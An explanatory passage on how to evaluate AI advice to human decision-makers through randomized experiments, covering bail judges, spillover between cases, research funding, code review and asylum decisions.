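The evaluator has to state the ratio she uses to weigh harmful releases against needless detentions, but people don't have to agree on it. She can also report the ratio at which the result would reverse. In the example where the advice only made judges stricter, a reader would want the advice if she thought a harmful release was twice as bad as a needless detention, but not if she thought they were equally bad.

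Finally, advice in one case must not affect decisions in another. A judge who sees the AI's recommendations in some cases may start to imitate them in cases where she sees none. Her decisions with and without advice would then look more alike, and the evaluator would underestimate the effect of the advice. The problem is more basic in research funding, where proposals compete for the same money. If a funder can afford only 50 proposals, approving one because of the AI's advice means rejecting another. Randomizing whole funding rounds would solve this, but each round would then count as roughly one observation instead of hundreds.

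Code review fits the method much better. A company could show its engineers an AI's recommendation for a random half of proposed changes, let the engineers decide which changes to approve, and count the incidents that the approved changes cause. It should hide the recommendation from the programmer who wrote the change, because they might otherwise fix a problem the AI had pointed out.

Asylum decisions have no measurable outcome that would show whether they were right. An evaluator could still randomize whether officers see an AI memo and measure how often it changes their decisions, but not whether the changes are improvements. Greater agreement among officers wouldn't show improvement either, because officers who read the same memo may agree by copying it. The evaluator could instead vary an irrelevant fact, such as how likable the applicant seems, and check whether it influences officers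 less when they have the memo. If the AI has the same bias as the officers, the memo could make them more biased.
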